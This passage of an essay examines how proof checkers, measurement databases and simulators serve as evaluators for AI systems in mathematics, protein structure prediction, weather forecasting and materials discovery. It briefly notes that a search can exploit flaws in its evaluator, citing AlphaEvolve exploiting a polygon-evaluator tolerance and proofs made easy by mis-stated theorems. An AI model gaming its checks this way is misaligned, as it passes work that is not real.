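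Lean has three standard axioms. They let a user treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as equal. A user can also mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and continue. Lean reports such gaps when someone checks which axioms a theorem depends on, so they are easy to find.

This guarantee has two weak points. The first is that the checking software can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem, for which Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in 4.34.0. A second checker written by someone else, preferably in another programming language, is unlikely to have the same bug.

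The second weak point is the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers begin at zero. If someone stated the theorem for natural numbers and forgot to exclude zero, the statement would be false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. A system could then "disprove Fermat's Last Theorem" in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. No kernel can detect this error, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

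An error that makes a hard theorem easy does more harm than one that makes a true theorem false. Anyone trying to prove the false theorem will fail and probably find out why, whereas a proof of the easy one will succeed. A theorem can become too easy if, for example, its statement includes a condition that nothing can satisfy, so that no case can contradict it. The search may also find such an error on its own, as AlphaEvolve found the tolerance in the polygon evaluator.

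Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed how to search for proofs with such a checker. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a separate geometry system it reached the silver-medal standard. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. At each point in a proof, a neural network proposes next steps, Lean carries them out and returns what remains to be proved, and the network estimates how far the proof is from complete. These estimates provide a score for unfinished proofs, which FunSearch lacked. A wrong estimate only wastes time, because the kernel still checks whether the finished proof is valid.

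*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements to train AlphaProof. Many translations were unfaithful, but this did little harm in training because the system could still practise on a wrongly translated problem. An unfaithful translation is a serious problem when someone wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

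### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model, and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a referee would need 68 years to read that many.

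Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them one by one and certifies the proof as correct:

1. Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it.
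2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file containing the complete proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? The communities put Mathlib's statement in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge's code proves. This rules out a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug? Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

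The fourth check mattered because the code compiled under Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits had found, as Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The independent checkers address this problem. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on a plain exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

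The proof checkers act as repeated tests whose errors are unlikely to coincide. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Those bugs would also have to let through the same false proof.

Checking the proof also took little computing time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran two independent checkers on the whole exported proof. One finished in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the other in just over three minutes on 64. Compiling the source code takes far longer, but people can skip that step by downloading the exported proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, because the checkers determine whether the proof is valid and anyone can run them again.

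The part that people still had to read is very short. Mathlib's statement is that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}\quad\text{and } s \neq 1, \quad\text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because zeta equals zero at every negative even number. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) shows that mathematicians had written the formal statement well before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the argument.

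Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to zeta. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing parts of these statements, which come from the release itself. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros that lie off the line with real part ½, including a whole column with real part 0. With "at least" in place of "greater than", the statements would have been false. Readers therefore have more to check in these statements than in the one about zeta, even though the same kernels accepted all the proofs.

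A pass in Lean also doesn't settle everything mathematicians care about. It shows that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. No program scores whether a proof's ideas will be useful elsewhere, and Williams reports that this proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

A formal proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. A reader of the written version may therefore be following an argument that no proof checker has verified.

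### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Two weeks after the Riemann proof, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such matching is also smooth in both directions.

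GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with $y = x^3$. The function is smooth and matches the real numbers one-to-one with themselves, but its inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because it has a vertical tangent there. This example shows only that one match fails, whereas to refute the conjecture, the model had to produce a space for which every match with the sphere fails.

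Trying the matches one at a time would never end, so mathematicians use an *invariant*, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If it differs, no smooth match exists. OpenAI released six papers dated 4 December 2026, and the lead paper uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, a theory originally used to tell knots apart. The Lean proof instead rules out a smooth match for one particular space by counting monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics.

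The theorem in Lean is the negation of the conjecture. According to GeekRadar, a public build of the published code accepted the proof with Lean's standard axioms and no gaps. One counterexample refutes a claim about all such spaces, so this settles the conjecture. The papers also argue, among other things, that there are infinitely many of these exotic spheres. According to OpenAI's release note, the formal theorem does not cover that claim.

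An error in the statement would cause a different problem here than in the Riemann case. The theorem asserts that a certain space exists, so if a definition were too loose, an object that no topologist would call a smooth space might qualify as the counterexample. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore begins by checking whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions.

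The lead paper's own argument had no formal proof when it appeared. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof of that route, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has a personal stake in the argument, having helped to invent the "lasagna modules" it relies on. Morrison links to a plan that divides the argument into pieces for formal proof, and invites readers to set their own AI systems to work on them. Morrison still wants this more interesting argument checked, even though its conclusion has a formal proof.

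### How agentic the systems were

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are non-agentic in the sense used here, because people chose the problem and wrote the loop, and the language model proposed code whenever the loop called for it. AlphaProof is also non-agentic, although it plans its proofs by searching several steps ahead, as a chess program does. All three systems fit step 1 of the argument very well, because none could have started without a fast, exact evaluator.

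The Riemann proof came about differently. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces long passages of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he led the collaboration to the right analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He mentions dozens of striking contributions by Claude, including how long to make a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

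According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. OpenAI's large October release of mathematical results required much less guidance, since most of the results came from a single prompt. A system that proves an open problem from one prompt has to decide for itself what to try and when to give up. OpenAI credits the Poincaré result to an unnamed internal model, which makes it hard to judge how that system divided up its work.

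More is known about a smaller result on the zeta function that Claude found in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch, and search 54 papers for earlier discoveries of it. Claude also offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. This work was agentic because Claude chose these steps based on what it had found. Claude and a staff member also worked on a formal proof, which passed the standard comparison tool's check.

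These results complicate the argument because the most impressive agentic results in mathematics also have exact evaluators. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline reads as if an insane person had written it, and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Without Lean, mathematicians might not have known for years whether the proof was correct.

However, Lean may have played a different role here than the evaluator did in FunSearch. FunSearch used its evaluator to guide a million small choices. Alpöge says that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", but it is unclear from this how much Lean guided the search and how much it only confirmed the result. A proof checker is a poor guide to a long proof because it doesn't measure how much each intermediate result, or lemma, helps prove the theorem. It can only confirm that the lemma is correct,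 and the Riemann proof contains well over a million separately checked definitions and results. Somebody has to choose which lemmas to attempt, and that choice looks much more like planning than anything in FunSearch's loop.

This gives some support to the view that harder research needs planning systems, but it is far from a clean test. The 2026 systems also had much stronger language models than FunSearch, and nobody has reported running those same models in a fixed loop on the same problems. AlphaProof is another reason for caution, because it used a learned substitute for the missing score within a fixed search.

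People also disagree about how far the success extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't cover that task, because it is limited to what people can test and no proof checker can verify a wedding plan.

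## Databases of measured answers, from protein structures to weather records

Researchers have to measure a protein's shape, since a proof checker can't work it out. The measurement can take months but only has to be done once. A computer can then compare any number of predictions with the result, each in a fraction of a second. A large database of measurements therefore takes little computation to use as an evaluator, though it is very expensive to build.

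A database can score only answers to questions that somebody has already answered, whereas a proof checker such as Lean can check the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Biologists mostly want the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured. AlphaFold was useful because what it learned from measured proteins carried over to unmeasured ones.

### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a shape which largely determines what it does in the cell. Laboratories deposit the shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind used it as the starting point for training AlphaFold, according to Hassabis's Nobel lecture. Many were repeat measurements. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AlphaFold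 2, reports structures for around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues.

To measure one protein structure, a team has to copy the gene, get cells to produce the protein, purify it, and examine it with X-rays, magnetic resonance or an electron microscope. Any of these stages can fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, by the economists Mohnen and Gans (2026), gives a typical cost of $100,000 to $300,000 and a typical duration of months to years. A large American programme tried to industrialise the work from 2000 to 2017. It cut the cost to between $66,000 and $138,000 per structure, but fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected reached the archive.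 Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* cites an expert estimate of $15 billion for recreating the whole archive, or about $88,000 per structure.

Free energy was, in principle, a cheaper evaluator. A protein generally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, so a program could generate possible shapes and score each by its energy. Mohnen and Gans describe two obstacles. A chain of 100 residues can take more than $10^{100}$ shapes, and no energy formula was accurate enough to pick out the right shape from the many wrong ones that score almost as well.

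A program can compute the energy of a predicted protein structure, but energy is still not a reliable way to judge the prediction, and decades of work with it did not solve protein structure prediction. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked AI coding agents to predict protein structures, then used two standard energy calculations to choose between pairs of attempts by the same agent. The calculations did barely better than guessing.

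### How AlphaFold 2 used the measurements

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence together with similar sequences from other organisms. The similar sequences matter because residues that touch tend to change together over the course of evolution. If a mutation makes one of them larger, for example, a mutation that makes its neighbour smaller may restore the fit. Training then repeats four steps:

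1. The network predicts a position for every atom except the hydrogens.
2. A program lines up the prediction with the measured structure at one residue, and measures how far each atom is from where it should be.
3. The program does the same at every other residue and averages the distances.
4. It calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect this average, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

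If $d_{ki}$ is the error in the position of atom $i$ when the two structures are lined up at residue $k$, the main part of the training score is

$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_{ki},\,d_{\max}),$$

for $K$ residues and $N$ atoms. The cap $d_{\max}$ stops a few very large errors from dominating. Suppose the network predicts both halves of a protein correctly but bends the joint between them the wrong way. Lined up at a residue in the left half, all the atoms in that half are in the right place, and the misplaced right half adds no more than the cap for each atom. The network therefore gets credit for the halves while it is still learning the joint.

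This comparison provides more guidance than the evaluators in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. A measured structure shows where the prediction should have placed every atom, whereas those evaluators score a whole program without indicating what the language model should change.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on around 10 million examples. In the final version, a quarter of these came from measured structures, so training involved roughly 2.5 million comparisons with experimental results. Running a new experiment for each comparison, at $100,000 each, would have cost $250 billion. The archive made this training possible because its measurements could be reused.

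### CASP's blind tests

A network could have a low error on its training proteins just because it has memorised them. To test predictions fairly, the biologist John Moult and others founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that researchers had been reporting successes on proteins whose structures they already knew. Every two years, CASP's organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are about to become public or are still being worked out. Teams submit predicted structures, and assessors compare them with the measured ones without knowing which team made which prediction.

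The usual score is GDT, short for global distance test. The assessors superimpose the predicted and measured structures and look at one carbon atom in each residue. They calculate what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If the percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5. A score around 20 means the prediction is largely random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details start to be right too. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

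At CASP13 in 2018, the best scores for the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. The first AlphaFold contributed to this rise and produced the best model for about a third of the targets. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 over all targets and was the best entrant on 88 of 97 (AlQuraishi 2020, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*). Its predictions for the hardest proteins usually scored above 80, while the next best scored below 60. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had not expected most predictions to pass 90 until the late 2020s.

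One assessor remarked that the AlphaFold 2 group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check using a protein from a microbe's cell membrane. No one knew its structure, so no one could have leaked it, and the researchers had been unable to interpret their X-ray data on it for almost a decade. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, but a sufficiently accurate guess at the shape can supply it. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough, and the researchers solved the structure.

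Researchers later repeated this test on a larger scale. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting points for solving 208 of 215 protein structures. All 215 had originally needed extra experiments, probably because guesses based on related proteins had failed.

### Confidence in place of an evaluator

When AlphaFold predicts the structure of a new protein, it doesn't compare its prediction with a measured answer. It may use related structures from the archive as clues, but it can't use them to check whether the prediction is right. A final step uses an energy calculation to remove physically impossible details such as overlapping atoms, but according to Jumper and colleagues, this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

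FunSearch needs its evaluator throughout the search, whereas AlphaFold needed the measurements only to learn, and a trained copy works without them. People who say that AlphaFold "relied on an evaluator" often obscure this difference. This distinction slightly weakens the argument, because a non-agentic system may be able to answer a new question without an evaluator if people have measured the answers to enough similar questions.

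AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy. For each residue, it predicts how well the distances to nearby atoms will match a measurement, on a scale from 0 to 100. It learned to do this during training, when the true accuracy was available. The estimate has served as an evaluator in two ways. During development, Jumper and colleagues had an early version predict some 350,000 proteins whose structures had not been measured, kept the confident predictions, and trained the final network on a mixture of these and real measurements. This improved accuracy considerably, although false positives can build up in this kind of loop. The finished system runs five trained networks on each protein and keeps the structure with the highest confidence.

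On average, the confidence score is well calibrated. Across 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data, a confidence of 90 corresponded to an actual accuracy of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so confidence accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in accuracy, and the accuracy of an individual prediction can be well above or below its confidence score.

AlphaFold's own confidence also remains reliable under some selection. In CASP16, the 2024 round, one group supplied about 8,000 AlphaFold models for each of many proteins, and other groups tried to pick the best one. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing by AlphaFold's confidence typically gave a model only 0.02 less accurate than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one of the best independent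 methods, the difference was about 0.05.

The score is less dependable in other uses. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* finds that very high-confidence predictions differ from structures in the archive about twice as much as two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differ from each other. *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM* describes an unidentified protein in the shell of a virus. AlphaFold gave high confidence scores to its predicted structures for all four candidate sequences. All four predictions may have been right, so identifying the protein required comparing them with the microscope data.

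Errors are more of a problem when several proteins bind together. AlphaFold gives a separate score from 0 to 1 for how well it has positioned the proteins relative to one another, and biologists often read 0.8 as an 80% chance that the predicted structure is correct. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, show that the score ranks predicted structures well but can greatly overstate how many will meet a quality standard, especially a strict one. They corrected this by matching scores to measured results. Applied to a different set of complexes, the correction made the estimates worse at two of three quality standards. Refitting it on about 30 measured complexes from the new set generally solved the problem. Biologists therefore need some new measurements even when they use the score as a stand-in evaluator on unfamiliar material.

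### Where measurements are scarce

If AlphaFold's success depended on its database, similar systems should do worse where the database has few structures. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but the Protein Data Bank added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. Almost every prediction was poor when there was no related structure to copy from, and neural networks did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think lack of data is the most likely reason, though RNA may also be harder to predict.

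AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, also predicts how proteins bind small molecules, called *ligands*. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* compares it with three similar systems and finds that the accuracy of all four depends on how closely a test case resembles the training data. In *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 17 of 36 (47%) unseen complexes of proteins with lipids (fatty molecules). Its success rate on a standard set of drug-like molecules was as high as 80.5%.

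A model's confidence is a poor guide to these failures. *Beyond rigid docking*, a review, describes tests in which researchers altered the part of a protein that holds the ligand, for instance by filling the pocket. AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand in nearly the same place and often gave high confidence to physically implausible structures.

Disordered protein regions move constantly between many shapes, so a database with one structure per entry doesn't contain the right answer for them. CASP16 included a flexible link of just six residues between two parts of a bacterial protein. Teams could submit up to 1,000 shapes and state how common each one was. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement the assessors had.

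CASP (2026) focused its 2026 round on such weak areas, including nucleic acids, ligands, and antibodies bound to their targets. Mao and Yang (2026) reported on 30 November, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among their structures by estimated quality, so it too relies on a learned estimate in place of measurement. The rankings compare teams with each other, so first place doesn't show that the predictions came close to experimental accuracy.

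These comparisons are between different kinds of molecule, which may differ in difficulty as well as in data. Zheng's benchmark is closer to a controlled test, because the same agents attempted the same CASP16 targets with and without access to the databases of sequences and structures. The agents could not use specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without, which is barely above a random prediction. Agents with access approached AlphaFold 3's performance on proteins with close relatives in the archive, but scored less than half as much on proteins without close relatives. The agents used the databases for clues rather than to evaluate their answers, but the result suggests that agents depend on stored measurements at least as heavily as AlphaFold does.

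### What biologists measured next

AlphaFold has also changed which measurements biologists add to the archive. Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins, fewer than 5% of which had a measured structure before AlphaFold 2. For each protein, they calculated the share of residues that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They then compared well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins by how the number of new measured structures changed after the 2021 release.

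New deposits rose by 41% for a protein that AlphaFold predicts confidently throughout. Follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of previously unmeasured proteins did not increase. The newly measured proteins tended to be closer relatives of proteins already in the archive.

Mohnen and Gans explain this by two opposing effects. A good prediction makes measuring a protein's basic shape less worthwhile, since AlphaFold already supplies it. But it also makes follow-up experiments cheaper, such as measuring how the shape changes when a drug binds, because the team can start from the predicted structure.

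Well-predicted proteins differ from others in ways that might have attracted more research anyway. For example, they tend to have many known relatives. Mohnen and Gans allowed for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends after 2021, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

The consequences for future systems are mixed. The archive is gaining structures with ligands and alternative shapes, which AlphaFold lacks, but fewer structures from new protein families and fewer new folds. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and laboratories have little incentive to measure such proteins to help whoever trains the next model.

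### Weather records

Weather forecasters have a comparable archive that grows every day. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere unevenly, so forecasters combine the readings with a physics-based model to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a global grid. A *reanalysis* applies one consistent version of this method to decades of old readings. The best known, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and covers every hour since 1940. It includes model estimates for places where nobody took measurements.

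Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to ten days ahead. During training, a program compared each predicted value with the archived one. GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It produces a forecast in under a minute.

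Weather forecasts are much easier to validate than predicted protein structures. CASP's organisers have to find unpublished structures and can hold a round only every two years, whereas researchers can check a ten-day forecast ten days later against weather that nobody could have included in the training data.

The score can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a storm brings 10 millimetres of rain to one town and none to the next. The usual training score adds up the squared errors:

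| Forecast for the two towns | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 and 10 mm (a storm, in the wrong town) | 200 |
| 0 and 0 mm (no storm) | 100 |
| 5 and 5 mm (drizzle in both) | 50 |

WeatherBench is a standard set of tests for machine-learning weather forecasts. A model that is unsure where a storm will hit scores best by forecasting drizzle, although a warning for the wrong town would be more useful to people preparing for a flood. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses this problem and argues that WeatherBench scores justify choosing one model over another only if they reflect the consequences of the decisions people will base on the forecasts.

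Forecasting centres have nevertheless adopted learned models. ECMWF began running one operationally in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces many alternative forecasts. The US National Weather Service introduced its own in December 2025. At the start of 2026, both organisations were running learned models alongside physics-based ones. The learned models still need a physics-based system to turn the latest readings into a starting point.

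### Building databases and contests on purpose

Neither archive began as training data for AI. Biologists wanted to share their structures, and meteorologists wanted to study past weather. Some funders now propose to create such resources deliberately. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA, disappointed by grand promises about AI, started to fund work on narrow tasks with public data and a hidden test set. Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors on science funding, calls this the *common task method* and lists four elements:

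- a task with a precise mathematical definition;
- a public, standardised dataset of high quality;
- one or more numerical measures of success;
- a continuously updated ranking of the entrants.

It also cites the biologist Erika DeBenedictis's suggestion that organisers should be able to produce new data on demand. They could then detect entrants that had only adapted to the old data, and collect the measurements that would help most.

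According to Renaissance Philanthropy, such datasets are rare because they benefit a whole field more than the team that builds them. Researchers also tend to ask what they could build with a grant of up to a million dollars, rather than which dataset would transform their subject. Choosing the task and planning the measurements may be the part of the work that needs an agent.

Evidence that the method works in other fields is encouraging but uneven. Renaissance Philanthropy quotes the statistician David Donoho as observing that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that used this approach, such as translation and speech recognition. But researchers may have chosen those fields because they were promising, so the pattern doesn't show that the method caused the success.

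In 2023 the Vesuvius Challenge published X-ray scans of a scroll that a volcanic eruption had carbonised in the year 79, and offered prizes for reading it without unrolling it. The winners trained neural networks that revealed more than 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of the text. No measured answer existed for the hidden passages, so specialists in ancient papyri had to judge the readings.

Another contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, asked researchers to predict events in young people's lives from survey data. It had a clear task and a numerical score, yet every model predicted poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this doesn't prove such events are unpredictable, since the sample may have been too small or the survey may have left out relevant information.

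CASP's history shows that a contest is not enough to produce progress. Lupas and colleagues describe an almost complete standstill between the fifth round in 2002 and the twelfth in 2016, even though the task, the score and the blind tests were in place. RNA structure prediction has also had contests, but methods still fail badly on molecules without known relatives.

The OpenBind project may help separate the effect of data from that of competition. It aims to measure 500,000 protein-ligand complexes within five years, about three times as many structures as the Protein Data Bank held when AlphaFold 2 was built. Ligand prediction already has contests, scores and capable models, so if accuracy on unfamiliar ligands rises sharply once the new measurements are available, the missing database was probably the main obstacle.

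## Simulators and the laboratory tests behind them

Researchers have no measurements of a crystal that nobody has made, but they can simulate how its atoms would behave. The simulation is approximate, and a search may find candidates for which the approximation is wrong, so someone still has to make the crystal and examine it.

### How GNoME scored its crystals

GNoME relied on a quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory, or DFT. A crystal's energy depends on how its electrons repel each other and are drawn to the nuclei. Calculating it exactly requires tracking all the electrons at once, which is impossible in practice for all but the smallest systems. DFT instead uses the electron density at each point in space, which in principle determines the lowest energy. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so researchers approximate it. The program calculates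 the energy and the forces on the atoms, moves the atoms slightly in the direction of the forces, and repeats until the forces vanish.

A low energy doesn't make a compound stable by itself, because the same atoms might have an even lower energy in some other combination. Take two invented elements, A and B, with one known compound, AB. Set the energy of each pure element to zero and suppose that AB has an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The four atoms of a candidate A₃B could also form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of

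$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.60)}{4} = -0.30 \text{ eV per atom}.$$

On a graph of energy against composition, this mixture lies on the straight line from A to AB. The lowest such lines form the *convex hull*, and a candidate's *energy above the hull* is its height above them. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.25 eV, it is 0.05 eV, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), above the hull and can lower its energy by separating into A and AB. If DFT gives −0.35 eV, A₃B lies below the old hull, counts as stable, and becomes a corner of a new hull.

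Now suppose that the search also finds A₂B, at −0.41 eV:

| Compound | Share of B | Energy (eV per atom) | Old hull | New hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₃B | 25% | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| A₂B | 33% | −0.41 | −0.40 | −0.433 |
| AB | 50% | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both candidates are below the old hull, but only A₃B is on the new one. A₂B is 23 meV above the new hull, because separating into A₃B and AB would lower its energy.

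This is why GNoME has two headline numbers. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million structures below the hull of earlier databases. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the new hull. Later discoveries may displace some of those, as GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 that earlier databases had listed as stable.

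The search was a generate-and-test loop with two evaluators, one much faster than the other:

1. Programs generate candidates. Some replace elements in known crystals, which produced more than a billion structures. Others propose only chemical formulas.
2. Neural networks estimate the candidates' energies and discard most of them. For each formula that survives, another program sets up 100 random structures.
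3. DFT calculates the energies of the remaining structures.
4. The results join the networks' training data, and the new crystals become starting points for more candidates.

Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. For candidates that began as formulas, it rose from under 3% to 33%. Earlier searches had managed about 1%, which means about 100 DFT calculations for each stable crystal, compared with one or two at 80%. The saving matters because simulating one crystal often takes days, according to a Berkeley materials scientist in Dairaghi (2026), *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. The networks made DFT practical for a search of this size, but they couldn't replace it. Their average error was 11 meV per atom, more than the 10 meV by which A₂B fell below the old hull in the example.

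GNoME also depended on people's earlier work. According to Berkeley Lab, its training used data and procedures that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, had developed over a decade. GNoME therefore fits step 1 of the argument, if DFT was reliable enough.

### What "stable" leaves out

The 80% success rate measures agreement with DFT. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated some energies with a more accurate approximation. Of the new crystals with two or three elements, 84% remained stable, as did 87% of the four-element crystals they tested. These results are reassuring about the choice of approximation, but both calculations treat a crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero, so they share any error from those assumptions.

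In a perfectly ordered crystal, each position in the repeating pattern always holds the same element. In many real crystals, similar elements share positions at random. Heat favours this disorder. When two elements share a set of positions equally, random mixing lowers the free energy by up to

$$kT\ln 2$$

per position, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is zero at absolute zero and about 76 meV at 1,000 °C, a common furnace temperature. If ordering the atoms saves less energy than that, the crystal will tend to form in a disordered state.

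Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found many GNoME entries that probably have this problem. One is TbSmSeO₂, whose predicted structure puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. Two of its five atoms could mix, so disorder would stabilize it by up to 30 meV per atom. The disordered version would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

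Cheetham and Seshadri, both experimental chemists, judged whether the predictions were novel, credible and useful. They picked ten of the 384,870 entries in the published list at random and found that each matched a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but if a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a random ten would have only about a 6% chance of including none of them. The entries could still be new compounds, since a known structure can contain a new combination of elements.

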